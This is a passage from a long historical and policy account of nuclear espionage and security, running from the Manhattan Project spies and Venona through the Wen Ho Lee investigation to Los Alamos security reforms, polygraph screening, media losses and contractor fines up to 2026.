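| Greenglass | Early 1945 | 1950 | 1950 | The courier Harry Gold |
| Seborer | 1945 | 1954 | 2019 | An FBI informant |
| Koval | 1940 | Mid-1950s | 2007 | Unclear |

The National Counterintelligence Center states that project agents learned of the espionage at Los Alamos in the late summer of 1945. If so, they did not learn who was responsible.

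### Venona and the courts

Venona was the American program to decode cables that Soviet officials in the United States and elsewhere had sent between 1940 and 1948. Soviet clerks turned each message into groups of numbers and added random numbers from a printed pad. This cipher is unbreakable if nobody uses a page more than once. But Soviet suppliers printed some pages twice during the war, so American analysts could compare two messages that used the same random numbers and gradually recover parts of both.

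Agents usually appeared in the decoded text under cover names. The codebreaker Meredith Gardner reported on these names in an August 1947 paper, which is listed in the CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage*. Investigators then had to find a person whose jobs and travels matched the details about an agent in the cables. In this way, they identified "Charles" and "Rest" as Fuchs, and "Mlad" as Hall.

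But Venona didn't expose all five. The codebreakers never read the 1947 message about Seborer, whose cover name was "Godsend." They also learned little about GRU operations against the project, which probably helps explain why Koval escaped notice for so long.

The government did not want to use the cables in court. Using them would have shown the Soviet Union which messages Americans could read, and a judge could not admit evidence that had to stay hidden from the defendant. The cables were also incomplete, and linking a cover name to a person required inference that a defense lawyer could attack. The FBI therefore treated a decrypted cable as a lead and looked for evidence it could present openly.

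One method was to get a confession. James Skardon, an interrogator from the British security service MI5, told Fuchs that MI5 was certain of his guilt but did not say how it knew. He let Fuchs believe he could keep his job by confessing. Fuchs denied everything at first but confessed after several interviews, and he spent more than nine years in prison. His case led investigators to Gold, and Gold led them to Greenglass, whose testimony helped convict his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, who were both executed.

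Another was to set a trap. In 1949, cables identified Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, as a Soviet agent. An FBI agent wrote a memo falsely naming Needleman, an Amtorg lawyer, as a government informant. Coplon stole the memo, and the FBI arrested her when she met a Soviet employee of the United Nations. Needleman lost his job over the publicity. The FBI did not yet know about his link to Seborer.

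Hall didn't confess when the FBI questioned him, and no witness came forward, so the government let him go. He acknowledged his spying only after the cables became public in 1995. The FBI also had trouble building a case against Seborer. It could not question people freely about him without putting Childs, its informant, at risk, and by then Seborer was living in Moscow, where he died in 2015.

### Would stricter vetting have stopped them?

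In principle, a stricter system could have excluded all five, but it would have needed two kinds of check. A ban on people with communist ties would have excluded Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, if someone had asked about their pasts. Koval's cover story gave no hint of communism, so an investigator would have had to check it against records and witnesses, starting with his birthplace.

Seborer's later career gives reason to doubt that a political ban would have worked so neatly. In August 1949, his commanding officer at the Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk. Within weeks, a review board overturned the recommendation and asked for more investigation. The laboratory decided in April 1950 that he could stay. He then moved to another Navy office, where an officer who knew him reported him again. He resigned in June 1951, nearly two years after the first recommendation.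 His brother Stuart, an Army employee, survived a similar inquiry in 1949 by indignantly denying any connection with communism. Membership lists would not have settled such cases either, because Needleman had advised a third brother, Max, never to join the party formally.

During the war, when the Soviet Union was an ally, reviewers would have been under even more pressure to keep skilled people. Stricter vetting would also have turned away many loyal people. Soviet agents were less than 0.1 percent of the project's workforce, while many of the era's leading scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union. A firm ban on communist ties would have excluded Oppenheimer. Groves testified in 1954 that he would not clear Oppenheimer again under the postwar law as he read it. A rule against uncertain foreign loyalties would have kept out Rotblat and perhaps many of the refugees from fascist Europe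 who did much of the project's physics.

Nobody can say how many months such losses would have delayed the work. Groves thought Oppenheimer irreplaceable, although he had good reason to want a director with a clean record. Excluding people can also give an adversary their talent. After the war, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven spying allegations, and he later built missiles for China.

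But the argument about irreplaceable scientists applies to very few of the spies. The project could easily have found another machinist to replace Greenglass, another electrical technician to replace Seborer and another radiation monitor to replace Koval. Hall was gifted but junior, and only Fuchs did work for which qualified people were scarce. The project could have kept its waiver for Oppenheimer and still investigated more closely the soldiers and junior staff it sent into its most secret buildings. But there were so many of them that a personal investigation of every technician would have required far more agents, and Groves was in a hurry.

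### The case against divided counterintelligence

Some analysts put more blame on the division of work between the FBI and the Army. A 1942 agreement gave Army intelligence responsibility for the War Department's own staff and much of the munitions industry, while the FBI watched Soviet officials and American communists. The two organizations distrusted each other. Smithsonian Magazine cites Arnold Kramish, a physicist who served with Koval, and others as saying that Groves did not want the FBI checking his scientists. Spies eventually have to meet their handlers, but the FBI followed the handlers while the Army kept the files on the staff.

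The project's wartime successes came when the agencies combined what they knew. In early 1943, the FBI and Army agents on the West Coast discovered that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information through local Communists to the Soviet consulate. The laboratory fired the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. In April 1944, the FBI found that a Soviet agent had made contacts inside the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and the laboratory dismissed the employees involved. The employees caught at both laboratories had already passed the project's checks.

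They also missed an opportunity at Oak Ridge. The FBI was watching Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and secretly searched his New York apartment in 1944. Agents found notes on experiments under way at Oak Ridge, so someone there was passing him information. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from either Koval or Seborer, both of whom worked there that year. Adams slipped out of the country in 1945, and the FBI didn't investigate Koval or Seborer for another ten years. Oak Ridge had a very large staff, so even a joint search might have failed, but agents could have started with the few people who had access to those experiments.

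Putting one agency in charge of security would not have let anyone read the Soviet cables sooner. The Army's agents were also busy with more than 1,000 investigations of suspected subversion and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and careless talk more than on disloyalty. A single agency with the same priorities might have missed the same people.

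The division of responsibility also cannot explain why American officials trusted Fuchs a second time. By November 1947, the war was over, the Soviet Union was no longer an ally, and the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over from the Army. A British official in Washington wrote to request clearance for Fuchs's visit to the United States that month, and the commission's general manager granted it by letter about two weeks later.

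## Investigating a suspected leak: the W-88 warhead and Wen Ho Lee

Investigators could learn from the Venona cables where a spy had worked and when he had traveled, and then look for a person who matched. In 1995, American officials had much less information. A document showed that China knew secret details of the W-88 warhead, but officials did not know who had supplied the details, from which site, or exactly when.

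The search led to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked in the weapons design division at Los Alamos. He lost his job, faced 59 criminal charges and spent nine months in solitary confinement, but the government never showed that he had given China anything about the W-88.

In May 1999, the Justice Department asked Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His team of lawyers and FBI agents collected about 42,000 pages of documents and conducted about 170 interviews, according to the opening chapter of his review, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*. The full review, the Justice Department's *Final Report of the Attorney General's Review Team* (2000), is the most detailed public account of the case, although censors removed many passages.

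### What the document showed

The W-88 is the warhead of the Trident II missile, which Navy submarines carry. The man who gave the CIA the document was a "walk-in," someone who offers secrets without being asked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports that the CIA later came to believe he worked for Chinese intelligence, which would mean that China chose to reveal what it knew.

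The Department of Energy was already studying other signs of a leak. Its intelligence office, headed by Notra Trulock, assembled a panel of warhead designers and intelligence analysts, who summarized their conclusions in nine points on two pages in September 1995. *The Predicate*, the Justice Department's chapter on the grounds for the investigation, describes the panel's limited finding that China had obtained some classified information, which helped it set realistic goals and avoid dead ends, but that it might have made its advances on its own.

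The FBI never received the nine points. Energy Department intelligence officials briefed its agents in October 1995, with no weapons designer present, and described a larger loss than the panel had established. Bellows concluded that this error led the FBI to spend years "investigating the wrong crime." Censors removed the details of both what the panel found and what the FBI was told.

The amount of information lost affected the choice of suspects. Few places hold a complete warhead design, but many hold documents that mention some of its features. Panel members believed that the information China had obtained was widely available within the nuclear weapons complex.

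### From many possible sources to one couple

The Department of Energy began what it called an administrative inquiry in September 1995. The inquiry had one investigator and an agent on loan from the FBI. The FBI could have taken over but chose to wait for the result. According to the Justice Department's *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, the investigators made four research trips in eight months and conducted only three interviews apart from those with counterintelligence staff. They kept interviews to a minimum to avoid alerting a spy.

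According to *Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling of the Espionage Investigation*, by Senators Thompson and Lieberman (1999), investigators looking for suspects wanted to compare three lists of Los Alamos employees: those with access to the W-88 information, those who had visited China between 1984 and 1988, and those who had met Chinese delegations at the laboratory. Los Alamos did not have the records to produce the third list. The investigators found 70 employees who had traveled to China, then picked out those who also had access.

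This method can find a spy only if the lists cover every place that held the secret. The investigators reviewed staff records from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore but never examined Sandia, the Pantex weapons plant in Texas or the department's headquarters. They had no authority over the Navy or its contractors, and nobody gave the FBI a list of outside organizations to check. A presidential advisory board later found that important W-88 information had been available at "numerous government and military entities since at least 1983."

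The investigators ruled out Livermore as the source because of a misunderstanding. They asked a scientist there for a date, and he answered "March 1990" because he thought they were asking about something else. A search for W-88 documents at the laboratory covered only one of its many vaults.

The FBI agent assigned to the inquiry saw that it had not gone far enough. In March 1996, he wrote a plan for the investigation he expected to come next. Investigators would determine when and where the information had been available in the United States, when China had obtained it, who had access to it, and who had the opportunity and motive to pass it on. The plan also called for further work at six locations. The FBI then gave him another assignment.

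Energy's intelligence office removed his plan from the report. The version the investigator signed said the team still needed to review records at several other places. The office replaced this warning with a statement that Lee and his wife, Sylvia, a secretary at the laboratory, "appear the most logical suspects." It also dropped a third suspect without any new evidence. The final report still carried the FBI agent's name, but he had never seen it.

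The FBI received the report on May 28, 1996, and opened a full investigation of the Lees two days later. It investigated nobody else. When a new supervisor in Albuquerque finally read the report critically in late 1998, he called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

There were good reasons to investigate Lee. During an FBI inquiry in the early 1980s, he at first gave deceptive answers about his contact with another suspect, and he admitted passing unclassified information to a foreign government. He visited a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory on official business in 1986 and 1988. His wife, Sylvia, had gone out of her way to host Chinese delegations. Bellows therefore considered Lee a proper suspect but thought the FBI was wrong to make him and his wife the only suspects.

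### The FBI's missed chances

The FBI had another lead on Lee before it heard about the W-88. Its Albuquerque office opened a preliminary inquiry in April 1994 and extended it five times, but did almost nothing. At the time, Lee was moving secret nuclear weapons data from the laboratory's classified computer network to its open one. The FBI closed this inquiry in deference to the Energy Department's work, so it had no active investigation of Lee from July 1995 to July 1996.

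The full investigation was little better. For much of the time, it was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence program, and managers there diverted two agents whom headquarters had sent to help. In September 1996, a weapons scientist told the FBI that the Navy and contractors would also have had the W-88 plans, but nobody followed up. The Albuquerque office had accepted the Energy Department's report "as if it were found truth," in the words of the Justice Department review. The FBI later agreed that the inaccurate account it received had caused it to narrow its search improperly.

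#### The computer nobody searched

In November 1996, the Albuquerque agent asked a Los Alamos counterintelligence officer, Terry Craig, whether employees had agreed to let the laboratory review their email. Craig found that Lee's division had not yet signed the waivers that were part of a new training program. He did not learn until 1999 that Lee had signed other forms in April 1995 consenting to monitoring. He also wrongly assumed that computers in the division displayed no monitoring notice at login. An FBI lawyer, working from incomplete information, advised that the bureau would need a warrant.

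Thompson and Lieberman thought it unclear whether the forms would have permitted the search the FBI wanted. But the Justice Department review concluded that Lee had no justifiable expectation of privacy and that the FBI could have searched his files at any time from 1994 to 1998. If that is right, for years the agents lacked evidence that a search of his files could have provided.

#### The warrant that never reached a judge

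The FBI waited nearly five months before it began drafting an application under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Such applications had to go through a Justice Department office before reaching a special court. The FBI sent its request on June 30, 1997. It asked for other kinds of surveillance but did not ask to search Lee's computer, and it never explained why.

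The Justice Department's lawyers rejected the request in August. They had to find probable cause that Lee was acting for a foreign power, and they thought much of the evidence was too old. Allan Kornblum, who supervised the application, said its main flaw was that investigators had looked into only two of several suspects. Other suspects had also had access to the information and had traveled to China, so he could not tell whether the Lees stood out.

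The FBI raised the refusal with Attorney General Janet Reno, which was unprecedented. An official who had never worked on such an application reviewed it, spoke to Kornblum but not to the FBI, and agreed with the refusal. He did not tell Reno his decision. The FBI did not bring the matter back to the lawyers for more than a year.

Bellows concluded that the evidence had been sufficient and that the lawyers should have sent the application to the court. But he found that the application repeated the Energy Department's false account of what China had obtained, so nobody who knew the facts could have submitted it. Kornblum's objection still seems a valid criticism of the investigation, whether or not it justified refusing the warrant.

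#### The suspect who kept his access

At first, the FBI wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets so he would not suspect an investigation. In August 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh told the Energy Department that this reason no longer applied, but the department left Lee in place until December 1998. He could still enter a vault containing 50,000 classified documents and use computers that held the most sensitive weapons codes, while the FBI was not surveilling him. In 1997, he copied more of this material onto a tape that investigators later labeled Tape N.

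### From dismissal to guilty plea

On December 23, 1998, an Energy Department contractor gave Lee a polygraph test and wrongly concluded that he had passed. He failed an FBI test in February 1999. During an interview on March 5, after years of argument over warrants, the FBI asked Lee for permission to search his office, and he signed a consent form. The search of his computer revealed the file transfers, which were the FBI's most important evidence.

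On March 6, the *New York Times* reported on suspected Chinese espionage at the laboratories. The next day, FBI agents questioned Lee again and made what Bellows called inappropriate and threatening references to electrocution. Lee lost his job on March 8. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said the timing was "strictly a coincidence." In April, agents searched Lee's home with an ordinary criminal warrant.

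Prosecutors obtained the 59-count indictment in December 1999 under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act. At Lee's bail hearing, Stephen Younger, who directed nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the codes and data could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands, according to the U.S. Senate's *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000). Lee spent 278 days in solitary confinement without a trial, CSIS reports.

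In September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. The judge sentenced him to time served and apologized to him for his confinement.

### What Lee did and what nobody showed

Lee moved secret weapons codes and data onto an open network and copied them to tapes. The codes simulate how nuclear weapons work, and Younger testified that someone who knew how to use them could design such weapons. Lee's actions were a serious breach even if no foreign government ever received a tape, because anyone who broke into the open network might have taken the files.

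The W-88 allegation was separate from the copying of codes. CSIS found no evidence linking Lee to the stolen warhead design, and prosecutors did not charge him with giving it to China. Lee's copying of codes in the 1990s showed that he was willing to break security rules, which gave the FBI a reason to ask more questions. But it could not show who had given China the W-88 information, which investigators thought had leaked between 1984 and 1988.

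US intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained nuclear weapons secrets by espionage (Congressional Research Service, 2000), so a leak may have occurred even though there was no proof against Lee. The FBI expanded its search beyond Los Alamos that same month and turned to the Defense Department in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. By then, any W-88 leak was at least twelve years old, and the publicity had warned whoever was responsible. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing, one senator said that because of the government's mistakes, "we may never know all the facts."

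### Peter Lee and the difficulty of a trial

Peter Lee, the laboratory contractor who disclosed secrets in China, was held under milder conditions than Wen Ho Lee, to whom he was not related. In 1997, Peter Lee admitted that he had discussed classified work with Chinese scientists, yet he spent his year of confinement in a halfway house. Wen Ho Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement before any trial, although nobody had shown that he had passed weapons secrets to China.

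Much of the difference came from what each case would have revealed in court. To convict someone of disclosing defense secrets, prosecutors usually have to show why the information mattered. An expert may have to describe it and answer the defense's questions. That testimony can confirm to a foreign government that the information it stole is accurate, or draw its attention to a part it had overlooked. In Peter Lee's case, the Navy feared that a trial would draw this kind of attention to its submarine program.

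The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 offers a partial solution. A judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary, but only if the defendant can still make substantially the same defense. If no summary meets that standard, the government may have to reveal the secret or give up some of the charges. A plea deal avoids that choice but also keeps the evidence from the public.

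### The argument over ethnicity

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said publicly that investigators had singled out Wen Ho Lee because he was Chinese American. An Energy Department plan from June 1995 gives his claim some support. It proposed starting with "US citizens, of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the warhead design, and called this logical because US intelligence agencies believed that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese.

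Bellows rejected the charge. His team found no sign that anyone had carried out that part of the plan. The investigators collected files based on people's access, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, and did not separate out Chinese Americans. Of the 20 Livermore employees named in the final report, nine were born in the United States and six in China, including one born to American diplomatic staff. According to the Justice Department review, Lee's name kept coming up because the FBI had investigated him before.

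*Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reported that the finding contradicted statements by two other government officials. Lee's supporters did not accept the finding. One of them, Cecilia Chang, said in Fox News' *Supporters of Wen Ho Lee Blast Federal Report* that a review by a federal prosecutor "cannot be objective." Bellows harshly criticized the FBI and his own department, which weakens that objection but does not fully answer it.

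His evidence is strong on the narrower question of whether investigators compiled a list of Chinese Americans and chose from it, but weaker on whether ethnicity affected how they judged people once they had the files. Scientists who speak Chinese or have family ties to China may travel there or meet visitors more often, and an investigator who expects China to recruit them may find ordinary contact more suspicious. China's recruiting preferences could help decide whom to warn about approaches, but they are very weak evidence that a particular employee is a spy. Kornblum noted that several other people on the list were also ethnic Chinese, so ethnicity could not have distinguished Lee from them.

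### How a sound inquiry would proceed

According to Bellows's review, the Energy Department should at least have repeated the experts' finding accurately, identified every location that had received the information, and compiled travel and visitor records for its own sites. A fuller procedure would add the FBI agent's discarded plan and the lessons about computers and access.

1. Establish what the adversary obtained. Investigators should read the experts' written finding and interview the experts, including those who disagree. Such interviews need not alert anyone new. The members of the 1995 panel already knew about the suspected leak, but the investigators never sought them out as a group.

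2. Count the possible sources before naming suspects. The inquiry should find the documents that contain the lost information, then list every office, military service and contractor that held them at the relevant time. If the agency lacks authority over some of these places, it should give the list to the FBI and state clearly which places it has not checked.

3. Apply the same tests to everyone on the list, and record the reason for each removal. The third suspect whom Energy officials dropped had in fact never held the clearance that investigators assumed. A check of that person's records would have provided a proper reason to drop the name, and might have led the investigators to check whether others on the list really had access.

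4. Settle the right to search work computers before a case begins. Employees can sign a clear consent form, and one office can keep the forms where investigators can find them. At Los Alamos, the laboratory had the signed forms, but the people handling the case did not know about them.

5. Decide what the suspect can still reach. Removing all access may alert a spy, while leaving it in place may allow another theft. A routine transfer or a quiet reduction in computer permissions may avoid both problems. If investigators leave access unchanged, they need a way to monitor how the suspect uses it.

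6. Consult criminal prosecutors early. The FBI hoped to prosecute Lee but did not tell the Justice Department's Criminal Division about the case, despite a rule requiring it to do so. Prosecutors could have advised on how to handle the interviews and searches. They could also have asked the agencies that owned the secrets what they would allow a court to hear, before the case depended on the answer.

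## Tightening a laboratory after a scandal, 1999 to 2026

On March 18, 1999, ten days after Wen Ho Lee lost his job at Los Alamos, President Clinton asked a board of outside advisers to examine security at the weapons laboratories. The board's report helped bring about a new government agency and many new rules. Los Alamos still had three more security scandals by the end of 2006.

### The Rudman report

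Warren Rudman, a former senator, chaired the board. In three months, his panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reviewed more than 700 documents. Their report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, came out in June 1999 and is widely known as the Rudman report.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) found that the Department of Energy had failed to act on warnings for as long as it had existed. Around the time the department opened in 1977, classified documents on the most advanced warhead designs turned up on publicly accessible library shelves at Los Alamos. Auditors, commissions and the department's own experts wrote scores of critical reports over the next two decades. In the last dozen of those years, the department went through a major shake-up every two or three years, yet most of the original problems remained.

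The panel put much of the blame on diffuse responsibility. In February 1998, Clinton signed a directive ordering the department to rebuild its counterintelligence program. Officials then argued over which laboratories the program would cover and how widely to use polygraphs, and some declared that the changes would not work. White House budget officials resisted paying for them. The laboratories did not receive the plan for carrying out the directive until March 1999.

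Energy Secretary Bill Richardson created a central security office that May, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board doubted that it could do much. The office's head needed a council's approval to issue policy guidance. He had no seat on the council, and most of its members ran the programs that his guidance would restrict.

The panel proposed moving the weapons work into either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or a fully independent agency. Rudman (1999) told Congress that the members had debated the choice but fully agreed that the laboratories needed more separation from the rest of the department and that the Department of Defense should never run them.

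The panel cited NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as evidence that good science and good security can coexist, and called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort." The comparison is weak because NASA does not design warheads, so foreign intelligence services may have tried less hard to penetrate it, and fewer investigators had looked for its failures. The panel was more convincing when it warned that reorganization would almost certainly not be enough, because security depended mostly on the attitudes of the people who worked at the laboratories every day.

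### A new agency

Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency, creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in the defense act that Clinton signed in October 1999. The agency opened in March 2000. Its staff answered to their own administrator and the energy secretary, and the act barred other department officials from giving them orders. Richardson at first blurred this separation by giving several officials jobs in both organizations, a practice Congress banned in 2000.

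In 2014, a congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies concluded that the reform, as the government had carried it out, had failed, partly because department and NNSA staff still had overlapping authority. The panel reviewed the management of the whole nuclear weapons program, so its conclusion is only indirect evidence about security. But it matches Rudman's fear that the department's bureaucracy would outlast any new structure.

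### Polygraph tests

The Department of Energy had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents, but it only began using them to screen employees in March 1999, starting with about 800 people in high-risk programs. That fall, Congress ordered the department to cover about 13,000. Richardson said in December that testing 800 would be enough. Congress added more people the next year, and at one point the department expected to cover more than 20,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

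A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same readings as lying. Screening is especially hard because the questions are general, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and honest people may not be sure of the answer.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists from the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, calculated how polygraph screening would perform in an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies. The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, and thought real screening would do worse. An examiner can set the test to fail people on slight signs of deception or only on strong ones.

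| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who fail for each spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 20 |

The sensitive setting catches most of the spies, but investigators must then find them among the 1,606 people it flags. The strict setting leaves only 41 people to investigate but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing the strict test barely lowers the probability that someone is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The strict test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but declaring everyone innocent would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

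The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, says research since 1980 shows that polygraph tests are 80 to 98 percent accurate. Even a test that judged 98 percent of spies and 98 percent of innocent people correctly would fail about 200 of every 10,000 innocent people. Those people would outnumber the spies who failed, mainly because spies are so rare, and a somewhat better machine would not change that. Doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have a more accurate second test, but no such test exists for spying.

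The committee did see some value in polygraphs, which may discourage disloyal people from applying and sometimes lead employees to admit violations during the examination. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, but the same belief can lead managers to relax other precautions. The National Research Council recommended that, if the department kept screening, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never directly to punishment.

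In October 2006, the department ended routine screening and limited mandatory tests to specific cases, such as when there were signs of unreported foreign contacts or when an employee was assigned to an agency that requires a test. It also kept random testing for some staff. The number of employees subject to testing fell to between 2,000 and 2,500. The public record does not show whether the larger program ever caught a spy.

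### Disks and drives

Wen Ho Lee had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes, so removable media were an obvious target for reform. Richardson shut down the laboratories' classified computers for weeks in 1999 and announced new controls on drives and tapes. But when the Rudman report appeared, a disloyal employee could still copy nuclear secrets to a tape and carry it out in a pocket.

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff found that two hard drives were missing from a vault in the weapons design division. The drives held information for a team that would disable a terrorist's nuclear device. Nobody told the Energy Department for about three weeks. In June, searchers found the drives behind a photocopier in an area they had already searched. Staff had not needed to sign the drives out, and the FBI never established who had moved them or whether anyone had copied them. The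 lapse did not surprise the members of Rudman's board, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

Los Alamos later put bar codes on its classified disks and checked them against an inventory. In July 2004, the laboratory could not find two of the listed disks. A laser had also injured a student's eye that month, and the director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory. Some activities did not resume for months. In January 2005, investigators concluded that someone had entered bar codes in the inventory for two disks that had never existed.

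The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost about $119 million, while the Energy Department's estimate was as high as $367 million. Much of the difference probably comes from how each counted the pay of people who did training and reviews instead of their normal work. NNSA also cut the University of California's management fee for the year by about two-thirds. An inventory can reveal a theft that nobody would otherwise notice, but its entries need to be accurate, and a laboratory needs a way to check an alarm before shutting down.

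A third case began in October 2006, when police answered a call at a trailer in Los Alamos and found classified documents on paper and on USB drives. Jessica Quintana, a subcontractor's employee, had been scanning old laboratory records and took some home. She said she wanted to catch up on her work, and investigators found no evidence that she had given the files to anyone. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the laboratory had not disabled some computer ports, so anyone with a USB drive could copy files.

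A new operator, Los Alamos National Security, had taken over from the University of California four months earlier. According to Government Technology, federal investigators blamed management failures by both contractors, and NNSA proposed a $3 million fine for the university, the largest the department had ever assessed. None of the three cases produced evidence that a foreign government had obtained anything, but they did show failures in the laboratory's controls. The laboratory did not know where its media were in 2000 or how many disks it had in 2004, and in 2006 it learned of its loss from the local police.

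### Foreign visitors and open recruitment

Limiting foreign visitors was a harder choice because visits were part of the laboratories' scientific work. The Government Accountability Office found in a 1997 audit that Los Alamos and Sandia ran background checks on only about 5 percent of visitors from countries the government considered sensitive. In 1999, Richardson ordered employees to report any substantive contact with people from those countries, and Congress required background reviews before such visitors could enter areas closed to the public.

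The rules are now much stricter. Since April 2025, a defense act passed in December 2024 has barred citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the nonpublic areas of weapons laboratories and production plants unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The ban makes it harder for a foreign intelligence service to use a visit to look around or get to know the staff. But it also excludes people because of their citizenship, without evidence against them, including some who might have been useful colleagues. Rudman's panel had urged the laboratories to keep drawing on immigrant scientists and to maintain unclassified contact with scientists elsewhere.

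A visitor ban also doesn't stop scientists from leaving to work abroad. In 2022, Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence on state-backed economic espionage, counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then joined research programs in China between 1987 and 2021. It reported that some of them worked on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and quieter submarines.

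Strider did not show that any of the 162 had spied, stolen secrets or broken any other law. Only 15 had been permanent Los Alamos staff, and many of the others were visiting scholars or postdoctoral researchers who would have had no access to classified work. The company also sells services to organizations worried about this kind of recruitment, so it has a reason to stress the danger. It relied on public sources and would have missed anyone who kept a new job quiet. Its stronger finding is that 13 of the 15 staff members were recruited through Chinese government talent programs, which offer money and laboratories to scientists who move. Taking such a job is not a crime in itself, but at least one of the 15 had held a Q clearance, according to Strider.

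Turab Lookman's case shows how limited the reach of criminal law may be. Lookman, a materials scientist at Los Alamos, applied to China's Thousand Talents Program and lied about it to a counterintelligence officer. He pleaded guilty in January 2020 to making a false statement, and a judge sentenced him to five years of probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving China secrets. In 2019, soon after his indictment, the Energy Department barred its employees and contractors from joining talent programs run by countries it considered risky. Under that rule, a laboratory can act on the recruitment itself, even if the employee hasn't lied about it.

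### Networks

In 1999, Rudman's panel said the computer networks of the nation's five weapons laboratories were still "riddled with vulnerabilities" (quoted in Nextgov, *Report berates DOE lab security*, 1999). Richardson asked Congress for an extra $50 million over two years for computer security. He ordered continual monitoring for unauthorized use and required all computers to display a banner warning users that the government could search their files. The banners removed one of the legal doubts that had delayed the search of Lee's computer.

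The best-known recent attack on those networks came in July 2025, when hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. The flaw affected copies that customers ran on their own servers. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. The Energy Department said that the attacks had reached a very small number of its systems, including some at NNSA, and that its wide use of Microsoft's cloud version had limited the harm. Press reports at the time, citing unnamed sources, said the hackers were not known to have obtained any sensitive or classified information.

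In October 2025, the trade publication CSO reported that the intruders had entered the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American warheads. One of its sources blamed Russian hackers instead of Chinese ones. Neither account gives evidence that anyone reached classified networks, which the department keeps separate from unclassified ones. That separation probably did more to protect weapon designs than patching quickly did, since nobody can install a fix before the software's maker knows about the flaw. Unclassified files can still reveal suppliers, schedules and the names of people worth recruiting.

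The Energy Department still seems to have trouble with basic IT management. An audit by the accounting firm KPMG found that the department had not completed an inventory of its information systems or fully set up a program to monitor risks, according to Edwards (2026) in *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program*. The findings cover the whole department, so they may not describe the weapons laboratories' most secret systems.

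### Fines and the people who enforce them

The law that created NNSA also gave the Energy Department power to fine contractors for breaking classified information rules. The department's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005) put that power into practice, with a limit of $100,000 per violation. The limit is now $187,668, according to the online federal regulations at eCFR, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

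In 2012, Sandia discovered classified information, including weapon design data, on 13 slides of an employee's presentation. The violations went back to 1997, according to Bradley and Tabirian's *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* (2015). Los Alamos's operator received a $192,500 penalty in 2015 over a classified shipment, according to ExchangeMonitor's *LANS Issued Final Notice for Lack of Control of Classified Matter* (2015). The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) faulted the operator's self-assessments as well as its loss of control over the material. In December 2022, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2022) cited Sandia's next operator for further violations.

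In the latest case, staff at the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, processed classified information on computers not approved for it. The laboratory is a branch of the Nevada National Security Sites and develops sensors and measurement tools for nuclear weapons work. According to a letter from the Department of Energy (2025), the contractor, Mission Support and Test Services, discovered the incident in March 2024 and reported it closed that August, but did not report the closure to the department's counterintelligence office until February 2025. Federal officials visited in June and opened a formal investigation in September.

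On October 16, 2026, NNSA proposed a $196,350 fine. It rated one violation at the highest severity level, which means actual harm to national security or a high potential for it. Officials have not said which applied, what the information was, or whether anyone unauthorized saw it, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026). The contractor had 30 days to respond and could contest the findings or ask for a smaller fine.

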